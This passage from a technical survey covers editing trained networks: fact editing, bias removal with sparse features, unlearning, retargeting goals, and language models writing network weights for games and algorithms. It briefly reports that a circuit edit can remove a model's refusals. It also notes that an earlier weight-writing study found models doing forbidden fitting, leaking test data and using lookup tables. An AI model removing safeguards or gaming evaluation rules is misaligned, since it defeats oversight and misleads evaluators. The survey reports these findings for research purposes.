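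In two dimensions, protecting one more key would leave no room for any edit. Real keys are much longer, with 16,384 entries in GPT-J, so there is more room, but each protected fact may use up some of it. The guarantee also covers only the keys in the editor's sample, so a rare fact outside it has no more protection than (0, 1) had.

### Facts that the model can state but not use

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and no longer count it among Seattle's landmarks. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A common test for them is MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a model to combine an edited fact with others. For example, if an edit makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of Argentina instead of Portugal, the model should no longer name the Portuguese president when asked for the head of state of his country.

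*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 3,000 MQuAKE edits, each made separately. The two more recent methods in the table are CaKE, which fine-tunes the model on artificial examples that use the new fact in several steps, and MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues' own method. "One step" means that the question asks for the edited fact itself, and "several" that the answer depends on two to four facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

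| Method | GPT-2 XL, one step | GPT-2 XL, several | GPT-J, one step | GPT-J, several | Qwen2.5-7B, one step | Qwen2.5-7B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| MEMIT | 46.8 | 8.5 | – | – | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 9.5 | – | – | – | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
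| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

Even the one-step results are well below those on CounterFact, where ROME succeeded on 100% of edited prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with only 61.5% here. The two tests use different facts, and this one requires the model to give the right answer, while CounterFact only requires it to prefer that answer to one alternative. Giving the right answer is closer to what a user would care about.

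The drop from one-step to multi-step questions is much larger. Part of it is probably unrelated to editing, because a small model such as GPT-2 XL often fails to combine even facts it learned in training. But with CaKE and MCircKE, the same model answers far more multi-step questions correctly, so weak reasoning can't explain the whole drop.

A more specific reason is that ROME's key occurs only where the model reads the subject's name. Suppose the edit changes Portugal's head of state, and the question is who is head of state in Fernando Santos's country. The word "Portugal" never appears, so the model has to work out the country before it can look up the head of state. By then, the computation may already have passed the edited layer. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method based on this idea, IFMET, which also edits later layers, where the model handles subjects that the text only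 implies.

Edits to the first fact in a chain can also fail because ROME's optimiser accepts any vector that makes the model output "Argentina" when asked about Santos's citizenship, even one that doesn't resemble the representation of Argentina that later layers use to look up a president. Shih and colleagues found a similar problem with steering vectors.

### Editing the circuit that uses a fact

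Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that answer two-step questions. They changed the person or thing in each question, then estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the model's answer. The largest contributions came from early MLP layers, as ROME would predict, but also from MLP layers 17 to 22 and some attention heads and MLPs in the last few layers.

They also restored individual attention heads to see which answers each one helped recover. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly helped with the intermediate answer, such as Portugal, and 9 mainly helped with the final one. The first group tended to be in earlier layers, with a median layer of 23 against 31 for the second. The other 31 heads helped with both, so the model does not neatly separate finding a fact from using it.

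MCircKE edits the whole of this circuit. For each new fact, it

1. builds a question of several steps from the old fact and the facts that depend on it, and a matching question about a different subject;
2. scores every connection in the model by how much it contributes to the difference between the answers, and keeps the top few thousand;
3. trains small changes to the weight matrices in that circuit on the new fact, and leaves all other weights alone.

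MCircKE therefore uses interpretability to choose which weights to edit and gradient descent to find their new values. Compared with ROME, it relies on more knowledge of where to edit and less knowledge of what to write there, since it has no formula for the new weights.

To check whether the location mattered, Zhao and colleagues tried the same training on other sets of weights, using 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large. The model scored 67.7% on multi-step questions when they trained the circuit, 39.3% when they trained the whole model, 26.0% when they trained only the MLP layers, and 15.1% when they trained a random set of connections the same size as the circuit. These differences are too large to dismiss, although the cases seem to have been easier than the full set, on which MCircKE scored 50.4%.

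This is probably the best available reply to Hase and colleagues, who showed that tracing a single fact doesn't help one choose an MLP layer to overwrite it in. Zhao and colleagues show that tracing a chain of facts can help one choose which attention heads and MLPs to train so that the model uses the new fact. The results are compatible, because editing almost any layer may be enough to change a stated answer, but an edit meant to change later reasoning has to affect the parts of the model that do it.

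MCircKE's first step finds the circuit with a question built from the same chain of facts that the test then asks about, although it trains only on the new fact. In practice, an editor who changes Santos's citizenship doesn't know whether someone will ask about his president, his currency or his passport. A fairer test would find the circuit with one chain and ask about another. The circuits for 200 different cases overlapped much more than random sets of the same size would, which gives some reason to hope that a circuit found with one chain would also work for others.

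The advantage also varies with the model. MCircKE beat CaKE by 15 points on GPT-2 Large but by only 3 on GPT-J. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most modern of the four models, plain ROME came second, 7 points behind MCircKE. Different methods can also find different circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that the choice of ablation used to score circuits can reverse the ranking of the methods that find them. A technical choice that has little to do with the fact might therefore change which weights an editor trains.

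So MCircKE only partly closes the gap. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edited model could state 87.9% of the new facts but correctly answered 46.2% of the questions that depended on them. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and they don't know how many facts can share the same attention heads before the edits interfere.

### Switching an edit on only when it applies

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses accumulating damage instead. It edits facts using transcoders and doesn't change the model's weights. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate MLP layers with sparse features, much as sparse autoencoders rebuild activations. For each fact, SCAN traces which features led to the old answer and selects the important ones that are active at the end of the subject's name. Gradient descent then adjusts the output of those features until adding the change in output to the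 model's activations produces the new answer.

When a new prompt arrives, SCAN traces its features as well and compares them with those saved for each edit. It measures similarity as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If an edit used features A, B, C and D, and the prompt activates B, C, D and E, the similarity is 3/5. The edit takes effect only if the similarity is above a threshold.

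Liu and colleagues tested SCAN on Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics after 3,000 successive edits, whereas existing methods deteriorated and eventually made the models collapse. Their comparison included MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

This result is useful for correcting many facts, but it is less surprising than it sounds. The original weights are still there, so any prompt that triggers no edit runs on the original model. SCAN mainly has to decide correctly when to apply each edit, so it is more like a well-indexed table of corrections than a model that has learned 3,000 new facts. Tracing every prompt also adds computation each time the model runs.

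The three fact-editing benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, including CounterFact, mainly test whether the model gives the edited fact, still gives it when the question is reworded, and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. The index may not work when a question depends on an edited fact without mentioning its subject. For example, if someone has edited Portugal's head of state, asking who is head of state in Fernando Santos's country may activate too few of the saved features, and the model would then name the old president.

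## Can a learned skill, bias or goal be changed by editing its circuit?

A bias or skill affects how a model handles every input of a certain kind, whereas a false fact affects only a handful of answers. To edit a bias or skill, someone has to find the mechanism behind it and then decide how to change it, steps that Zhang and colleagues call locating and steering. Their survey lists three kinds of steering: changing a component's strength, adding vectors, and training only the chosen components. In the third kind, the editor uses interpretability to choose the components, but gradient descent determines how they change. Such an edit may work well, but it is weaker evidence that anyone understood the mechanism.

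### Removing a detector

Olah's 2020 slides describe an early edit that removed InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads and necks. The network then misclassified animals facing right. The editor specified this change completely, and the result fits the account of two mirrored pathways. But the slides describe the edit in only one sentence, and they don't report error rates or whether the network still classified left-facing animals correctly, as it should have. Almost any damage makes a network worse at something, so the important question is whether the edit affected only right-facing animals, which we don't know.

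### A classifier that learned the wrong thing

Removing part of a network that has learned an unwanted behavior can improve it. The best-known attempt is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on short professional biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

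The classifier was then tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

The classifier was a simple linear one, which read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Marks and colleagues had sparse autoencoders for every layer of the model. SHIFT has four steps:

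1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's performance on its biased training data.
2. Have a person look at each one and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

Step 1 estimates the features' effects from gradients because there are too many features to ablate one by one. Suppose a feature has strength 3, and the classifier's error falls by 0.2 for each unit of strength. Setting the feature to zero should then raise the error by about 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The estimate is exact only if the error changes at a constant rate, so Marks and colleagues measured the rate at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

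This gave them 67 features. For each one, they read the ordinary text that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to write "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

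To see why this helps, imagine a classifier that adds 1 point for nursing words, adds 2 for female words, and subtracts 2 for male words. It outputs "nurse" if the total is positive and "professor" otherwise. A male nurse scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels him a professor. Setting the gender features to zero raises his score to 1, and the classifier correctly labels him a nurse.

The table gives the results on the balanced test, in percent. Gender accuracy should be close to 50, which is what a classifier that ignores gender would get. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group, out of four, where it was lowest.

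| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier limited to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

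SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, even though it used no balanced data. Retraining on the biased biographies didn't bring the bias back, because the gender features stayed at zero and the classifier had little else to detect gender with. Choosing the features by human judgement matched choosing them automatically on average accuracy and clearly beat it on the worst group, even though the automatic method used gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't need.

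The editors specified the main change here and could say in advance what it should do. But they had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for, and an unknown shortcut would be harder to find and remove. They also chose features mainly by what each one seemed to mean, and made little use of the connections between them. SHIFT is therefore good evidence that people can use a list of labelled features, but weaker evidence that they can use a circuit diagram.

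### Does this need sparse autoencoders?

The biographies turned out to be an easy test. A later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that ten of the 55 features came from the autoencoder for the token vectors, before any layer of the model has run, so they could only respond to individual tokens such as "she". Removing just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

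Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies, then training a classifier on an early layer, was even simpler and worked better, with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. The classifier reached 92.7% accuracy when it used another model's token vectors and none of that model's layers.

The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and that seems fair, because you can delete gendered words only if you already know that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is supposed to help you find that out. Still, anyone who checked which words affected a classifier's answers would probably notice if it relied on "she". The features would be much more useful for finding a shortcut that no single word reveals, such as a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers during training) scoring flattering answers above correct ones.

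Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders. The score is

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy from unbiased training − original accuracy)

For the original experiment without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. They replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose judgements agreed only moderately with human ones, and found that a single newer autoencoder could do well without one at every location. They also tried choosing the features with a classifier trained to detect gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, uses this version, which is quick and doesn't rely on Claude's judgements but requires gender labels. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession,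 but not that someone reading its features would have noticed the problem.

Individual neurons may also be better units for editing than they first seemed. Marks and colleagues gave up on using SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. People rated the features in the biography circuit at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the neurons at 36.0. However, most of those "neurons" were single entries in vectors that layers add to or read from the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the activations inside the MLP layers and a better method of estimating effects. About 200 of these neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. This removes one reason for preferring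 autoencoders, but it doesn't show that a person could interpret 200 neurons and pick out the ones to delete.

Removing only the bias is harder when the model still needs the information behind it. For example, a model should recognise that a name is usually a woman's without assuming that its owner is a nurse. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that ablating features in Gemma-2-9B could reduce bias without harming recognition of demographic groups. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked best for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while choosing features that correlated with the group worked better for bias about education. So even with good features, an editor may have to try several ways of choosing them.

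### Strengthening a skill

Making a model better at something is usually harder than making it ignore something, since setting a feature to zero won't add an ability. Editing might still help if the model has a mechanism for the right answer that other mechanisms sometimes override. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on school mathematics.

Their method begins by finding the token at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collect one correct and one incorrect solution from the model. They then give the model longer and longer beginnings of the incorrect solution and let it finish each one in its usual way. The pivotal token is the first one that makes the final answer wrong. In a problem about absent schoolchildren, the model went on to the right answer if "6 girls were absent, but" was followed by "the", but not if it was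 followed by "no".

Next, they look for a small set of attention-head parts and MLP neurons that favour "the" over "no". An optimiser searches for the set that helps most when its outputs are doubled, with a penalty for each component included. Leaving those outputs doubled would have been a specified edit. Instead, they return the outputs to normal and train the chosen components' weights to make the right word more likely. Gradient descent therefore finds the circuit and also determines how it is changed.

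Prakash and colleagues also ran the same training without restricting it to the circuit and compared both with LoRA fine-tuning on the original problems. The figures are accuracy before editing, in percent, followed by the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Before | Training the circuit | Training any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
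| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 |

Changing only 0.17% of Gemma-2-9B's components was enough for a gain of 7.4 points, but training the whole model did about as well. The differences between the two methods were about as large as the variation between runs. Training only the circuit didn't clearly reduce side effects either, since no score on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness fell by more than 0.6 points with either method.

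Choosing the right word made more difference than choosing the right components. With a cruder rule that took the first word at which the two solutions differed, every gain was smaller. Under that rule, restricting training to the circuit did help in one case. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.4 points on TriviaQA, a quiz test, compared with 4.0 when any component could change.

The mathematics test was also fairly close to the training data. It contained 100 problem templates, each with many versions, and the researchers put different versions of the same template in the training and test sets. The models got better at those kinds of problem, but the gains don't show that a circuit for mathematical reasoning in general became stronger.

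### Is there one circuit for one skill?

Training the circuit had no special advantage, possibly because skills don't have circuits of their own, at least in the form that current methods find. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They first looked for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, then ablated each circuit and measured how much performance dropped on every task.

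If each circuit were specific to its task, removing the addition circuit would harm addition much more than removing the circuit for science questions would. On average, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks shared many MLP layers, which the model seems to need for almost everything.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that mattered differed between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered in at least half the examples. So an editor can choose large parts that affect too much or small ones that miss most of the cases.

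The two methods also found different circuits. On a scale where 1 means identical, their circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. What counts as "the circuit for addition" therefore depends partly on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani switched components off instead of training them, so their results don't directly explain why the choice of circuit mattered so little in the experiments of Prakash and colleagues, but they do make that finding less surprising.

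### Removing knowledge where the model looks it up

People sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model, for example because it could help someone make a weapon. Ordinary fine-tuning can teach the model to stop giving an answer without removing the information, so a reworded question or a little more training may bring the answer back.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget which sports certain athletes play by training only the MLP layers that seem to look up facts about an athlete when the model reads the name. They compared this with training components chosen by their effect on the final answer. Training the lookup layers made the forgetting carry over better to other forms of question, and made it harder to teach the model the facts again.

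A likely explanation is that methods that look for the components with the largest effect on the answer often find those that extract or write the fact. If those components stop working, the fact is still in the residual stream for another component to use. Knowing what a component does was therefore more useful than knowing that it affected the answer. As with mathematical reasoning, though, interpretability only showed where to edit, and the new weights that made the model forget an athlete's sport came from gradient descent rather than being written by hand.

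Seth and colleagues mention two related results. Choosing which weights to change by their role in a circuit can make unlearning survive quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Adding a calculated change to the weights in one circuit can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. This second edit comes closer to a specified change, and it shows that people can use the same tools to remove safeguards.

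### Retargeting a search

A goal affects behaviour more widely than a bias or a single skill does. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that one might change an AI's goal with a single replacement, which he called retargeting the search. He assumed that a capable network would contain a general search process that accepts any goal and looks for ways to achieve it. He also assumed that the network would have its own concept of something people want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. With good enough interpretability tools, someone could find the search process and make that concept its target.

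Editing a network's goal is an attractive idea because the network would already have its knowledge and abilities, so the editor wouldn't need to write them by hand. The edit would only change what the network used them for. If the new goal turned out to be wrong, the editor could replace it again.

The most basic objection is that the search process may not exist. Search is slow compared with learned rules of thumb, and training rewards networks that get good results with limited computation. A network trained for one goal may therefore consist largely of shortcuts that work only for that goal. Stockfish, a chess program, searches through possible moves, but it relies on estimates of who is winning and can look up endings in precomputed tables. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still work, but those estimates and tables would be of little use.

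Wentworth expected a general search process to have general rules of thumb, or to work out new ones for each goal, much as people do when they take up an unfamiliar game. But if a network evaluates only ten plans, the result depends heavily on which ten it generates. If the old goal still shapes those plans, changing how the network chooses among them may achieve little. Sceptics have also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human this way, even with full access to the brain.

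Another objection is practical: retargeting needs interpretability good enough to find both the search process and the right concept, while other proposals can use much weaker tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and even a rough sign that one system's computation involves something dangerous could help the judge.

### A maze agent with a movable target

Turner and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2023 on a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained the network to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network had learned two goals, and which one it followed depended on the maze.

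A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Turner and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, with high values near its position. If that is how the network represents its target, writing a high value elsewhere in the grid should draw the mouse there. They tried this, and it often worked, even when they changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

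They could also make the mouse largely ignore the cheese. They recorded the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference whenever the network ran.

A person specified these changes and predicted their effects, but could only partly control the mouse. It was easier to attract to some places than others, particularly those near its normal route to the top right corner. The goal of reaching that corner also didn't depend only on the cheese channels, because the network represented its goals redundantly in several places.

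The experiment supports Wentworth's idea that a trained network can have a target that someone else can move, but it is much weaker evidence for general search. Editing the channels could change which square the mouse approached, but could not give it a different kind of goal, such as avoiding the cheese or visiting every corner. The experiment also did not show that the network compares possible routes before it moves. The network could have learned rules for heading towards wherever those channels have high activations. The edits were also temporary, like other activation edits.

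A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, provides better evidence of planning. In 2025, Bush and colleagues found that the network represents its planned routes and revises them before it acts. When they added vectors for a different route, the network could adopt that route, even if it was longer. This changed its plan but not its goal of getting the boxes onto the squares.

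No one appears to have published an experiment that finds a general search process in a large language model and gives it a new target. The closest may be Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyming couplets. They replaced the word that Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning to rhyme with, which changed how the next line ended. The edit redirected a goal that lasted for one line of verse, but it didn't change whatever led the model to write a couplet.

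## Can a language model write the weights of a new network?

Someone who writes a whole network chooses every number in it, so they don't have to find anything inside it first, but they do have to build everything it needs to work. Until 2026, people wrote the weights with formulas or compilers. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which a general-purpose language model wrote them from a plain description of the task. The model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

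### Game players written in one reply

The post's first writing experiment used three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. Astra got each game's rules and source code and had to return all the weights in one reply. It couldn't run code, play the game or test the network. Takehi and colleagues compared the scores of Astra's networks with those of networks they had trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In this standard method, a network plays repeatedly and training strengthens the choices that led to higher scores.

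| Game | Written by Astra | Trained for 100 million steps | Trained for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra wrote a competent Breakout player without any practice, which is impressive. But the table doesn't show that writing weights works better than training them, because the trained networks were probably poor. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that another group reported a score of about 679 on the same game with well-tuned PPO, though its setup may have differed.

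Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, also repeated the experiment. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Compared with the original experiment, it did slightly better on Asterix and about half as well on Seaquest. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network it had seen, they asked it for networks to play two altered versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. These averaged 515, while a network written for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either.

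The original Breakout network is easy to follow and uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. In the network that Goworek and colleagues analyzed, two neurons in the first layer compute the ball's direction. Another four predict where it will come down, allowing for bounces, and the second layer steers the paddle to that column. The network ignores the bricks.

### Balancing a pole with six numbers

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on different tasks, and fixed the grading rules beforehand. The simplest task is CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right at every step. The network receives the cart's position x and velocity x′, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ′, all of them positive to the right. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an output for each push, which makes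 4,610 weights and biases. Claude set six of them and left the rest at zero. Four of the six make one neuron compute

s = 1.0x + 1.7x′ + 19θ + 3.5θ′

and the other two pass the result through the second layer to one of the outputs. The other output stays at zero, so the sign of s picks the push: right if s is positive and left if it is negative.

Suppose the cart is slightly right of centre (x = 0.1) and moving left (x′ = −0.2), while the pole leans right (θ = 0.05) and is slowly coming back up (θ′ = −0.1). Then s = 0.1 − 0.34 + 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.36, and the controller pushes the cart right to get it under the pole. If the pole is coming back faster, at θ′ = −0.3, s = −0.34, and the controller pushes the cart left to stop the pole from overshooting.

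The sign of the first term is correct, though it seems wrong because it pushes a cart that is right of centre, with its pole upright, further right. This push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to follow it back towards the centre.

All three networks that Claude wrote for this task got the maximum score of 500. Unlike most trained networks, they came with a reason for every weight. Claude explained that the four numbers match those from LQR, a textbook method that calculates a control rule from the equations of motion.

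The other tasks went less well. In this table, higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero. The final training budget was 5 or 10 million steps.

| Task | Trained, 100,000 steps | Trained, final | Written, median | Written, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.3 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | −200.0 | −200.0 | −110.1 | −103.7 |
| LunarLander | −1495 | 266.1 | 251.3 | 260.6 |
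| Breakout (Atari version) | 2.2 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 51.2 |
| Acrobot | −90.8 | −76.4 | −283.4 | −172.8 |

In MountainCar, a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth until it gets over a hill. The known solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. Claude encoded this with a neuron that computes tanh(1000v), where v is the velocity. Even at v = 0.01, its output is tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1, so the neuron works as a switch.

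The altered games in Goworek and colleagues' test rule out a memorised network, but Claude could still remember a strategy, and it clearly did. For LunarLander, it rebuilt from memory a controller that comes with the game's software. For Breakout, it recalled which bytes of the console's memory hold the positions of the ball and the paddle.

This approach failed on one task, Acrobot, in which a motor at the elbow of a two-part arm has to swing the arm up as quickly as possible. Claude worked out a rule from the physics that usually got the arm up, but slowly. In one of its three attempts, Claude used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced no weights.

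Kundu then let Claude test its networks in batches of 32 practice episodes. Both Acrobot runs began with the motor turning the wrong way, which Claude noticed and corrected. With five batches, its Acrobot network scored −84.8 using four non-zero weights, still below the fully trained network's score. On Breakout, 25 batches raised the score to 184.7 in one run and 92.1 in another. The Breakout run with five batches scored zero because Claude made a last correction that it had no batches left to test, and the corrected network never served the ball.

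### A Go player with 1.5 million weights

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that plays Go on a 9 by 9 board. The network had six hidden layers of 512 neurons. Astra could use Python to construct the weights, but could run the network only in a limited number of practice batches of 128 games each. With no practice, Astra's network won more than half its games against each of two small trained networks. With 50 batches, it beat a network of the same size that had been trained on 20 million games.

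In Kundu's replication, Claude wrote its first network without seeing it play, at a cost of $0.70. The network won 94% and 88% of its games against two small opponents and 85% against one of equal size. These opponents were much weaker than the original ones. The equal-sized opponent had trained on only 0.71 million games, and it lost 42% of its games against a simple bot that captures stones when it can and otherwise plays almost at random. Practice didn't clearly help, as the average win rate was 88.8% with no practice batches and 90.2% with 50.

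Claude built these networks out of small tactical rules. One such rule could favour a move that captures a single enemy stone. Let e be 1 if an enemy stone is on a certain point and 0 otherwise, and let a, b and c show in the same way whether the player's own stones occupy three of that point's four neighbours. A neuron that computes max(0, e + a + b + c − 3) outputs 1 only if all four stones are present. If the fourth neighbour is empty, playing there captures the enemy stone, so the network adds a bonus to that move. Handling longer chains of stones takes more neurons or more layers. Claude acknowledged that its networks could not judge whether a group of stones would survive.

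### Games that nobody had published

Breakout and Go are famous, so good strategies for them are common in language models' training data. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, used 20 unpublished puzzle games. Language models read each game's source code and some of its levels, then wrote the weights for a network with a fixed architecture and 57,289 parameters. The models could revise the weights up to three times after seeing how the network failed on the levels they had read. Lehmann kept other levels back for testing.

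The four language models that did best wrote networks that solved 33% to 56% of test episodes on the new levels. Replaying known solutions or repeating fixed actions solved at most 4%, so the networks were applying the rules to new situations. Networks of the same design trained on the known levels solved at most 11%, though the comparison is uneven because only the language models had read the rules. The written networks also still worked when the games' appearance changed, while the trained ones did much worse.

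However, when Lehmann asked the same four models to write Python programs for these games, the programs solved 97% to 100%. If you can read a game's rules, it is better to ask a model for a program than for weights.

One reason to want a network anyway is that training might improve it further. Lehmann tried this with PPO, but the first update removed most of the written networks' success, as did a random change of the same size. This may be partly because this network repeats one block 128 times before each move, so an error that grows by 1% per pass ends up 3.6 times as large. When Lehmann asked for weights that would tolerate noise, two of three writers produced them, but PPO's first update to those networks was larger and still ruined them.

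### Arithmetic and sentiment

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote small transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting, and for four language tasks. The Claude models were not allowed to train the transformers, but they saw a score after each of 30 to 50 versions.

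On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every network whose weights Claude Opus 5.5 wrote got every hidden test example right. The network for the greatest common divisor uses Euclid's method of repeated subtraction, which replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). For example, (12, 18) becomes (6, 12), then (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three neurons that replace negative numbers with zero are enough for one step. If they compute p = max(0, A − B), q = max(0, B − A) and r = max(0, A), then |A − B| = p + q and min(A, B) = r − p. The network repeats this step 1,000 times, exactly as many as the pair (999, 1) needs. The test used numbers of up to three digits, and there is no evidence that the network would handle much larger ones.

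The language networks were cruder. The one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative matches them against 1,515 word patterns that Claude wrote by hand, and an attention layer flips positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". Rules like these gave respectable results on sentiment and two other language tasks. On the fourth task, recognising paraphrases, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

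Mehta and colleagues then had Claude describe each network in at most 200 words and gave a fresh session only that description and the task. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were again perfect, and the language ones lost 1.4 percentage points on average. This is a good test of whether a network is readable, and most trained networks would fail it. It is less clear how much the language networks depended on the writer's understanding, because the writer could keep any change that raised its score. The ban on training also relied on instructions and later audits. Lehmann notes that an earlier version of this work documented forbidden fitting, leaked test data and lookup tables.

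### Programs in network form

These examples suggest that the writer first works out an explicit solution, such as "move under the ball", and then encodes it in weights. Lehmann calls the results "programs in network form". When the writers in those experiments could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

The strongest evidence comes from turning the networks back into programs. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Programs written from bad networks also reproduced those networks' mistakes.

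Earlier models learned to devise a strategy before they could put it into weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program for Breakout that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

I think this account is right about the networks, but I am less sure how the writers arrive at them. Astra's reasoning is hidden, and Kundu could read only summaries of Claude's. The rules of the experiments also leave a writer little choice but to construct the weights from something it can state, because it may not fit them to data or search through many versions. A language model that was free to use both methods might produce a network that looks much more like a trained one, but the result would be weaker evidence about whether the model can write weights.

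For these tasks, the language model does roughly what Tracr does, but it also comes up with the program, and its translation of that program into weights is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Tasks with no known algorithm

People train networks mainly for tasks that nobody can write a program for. Goworek and colleagues tried one such task by asking Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without showing it any images. The network's first layer was designed to detect strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its second compared these with several imagined versions of each digit.

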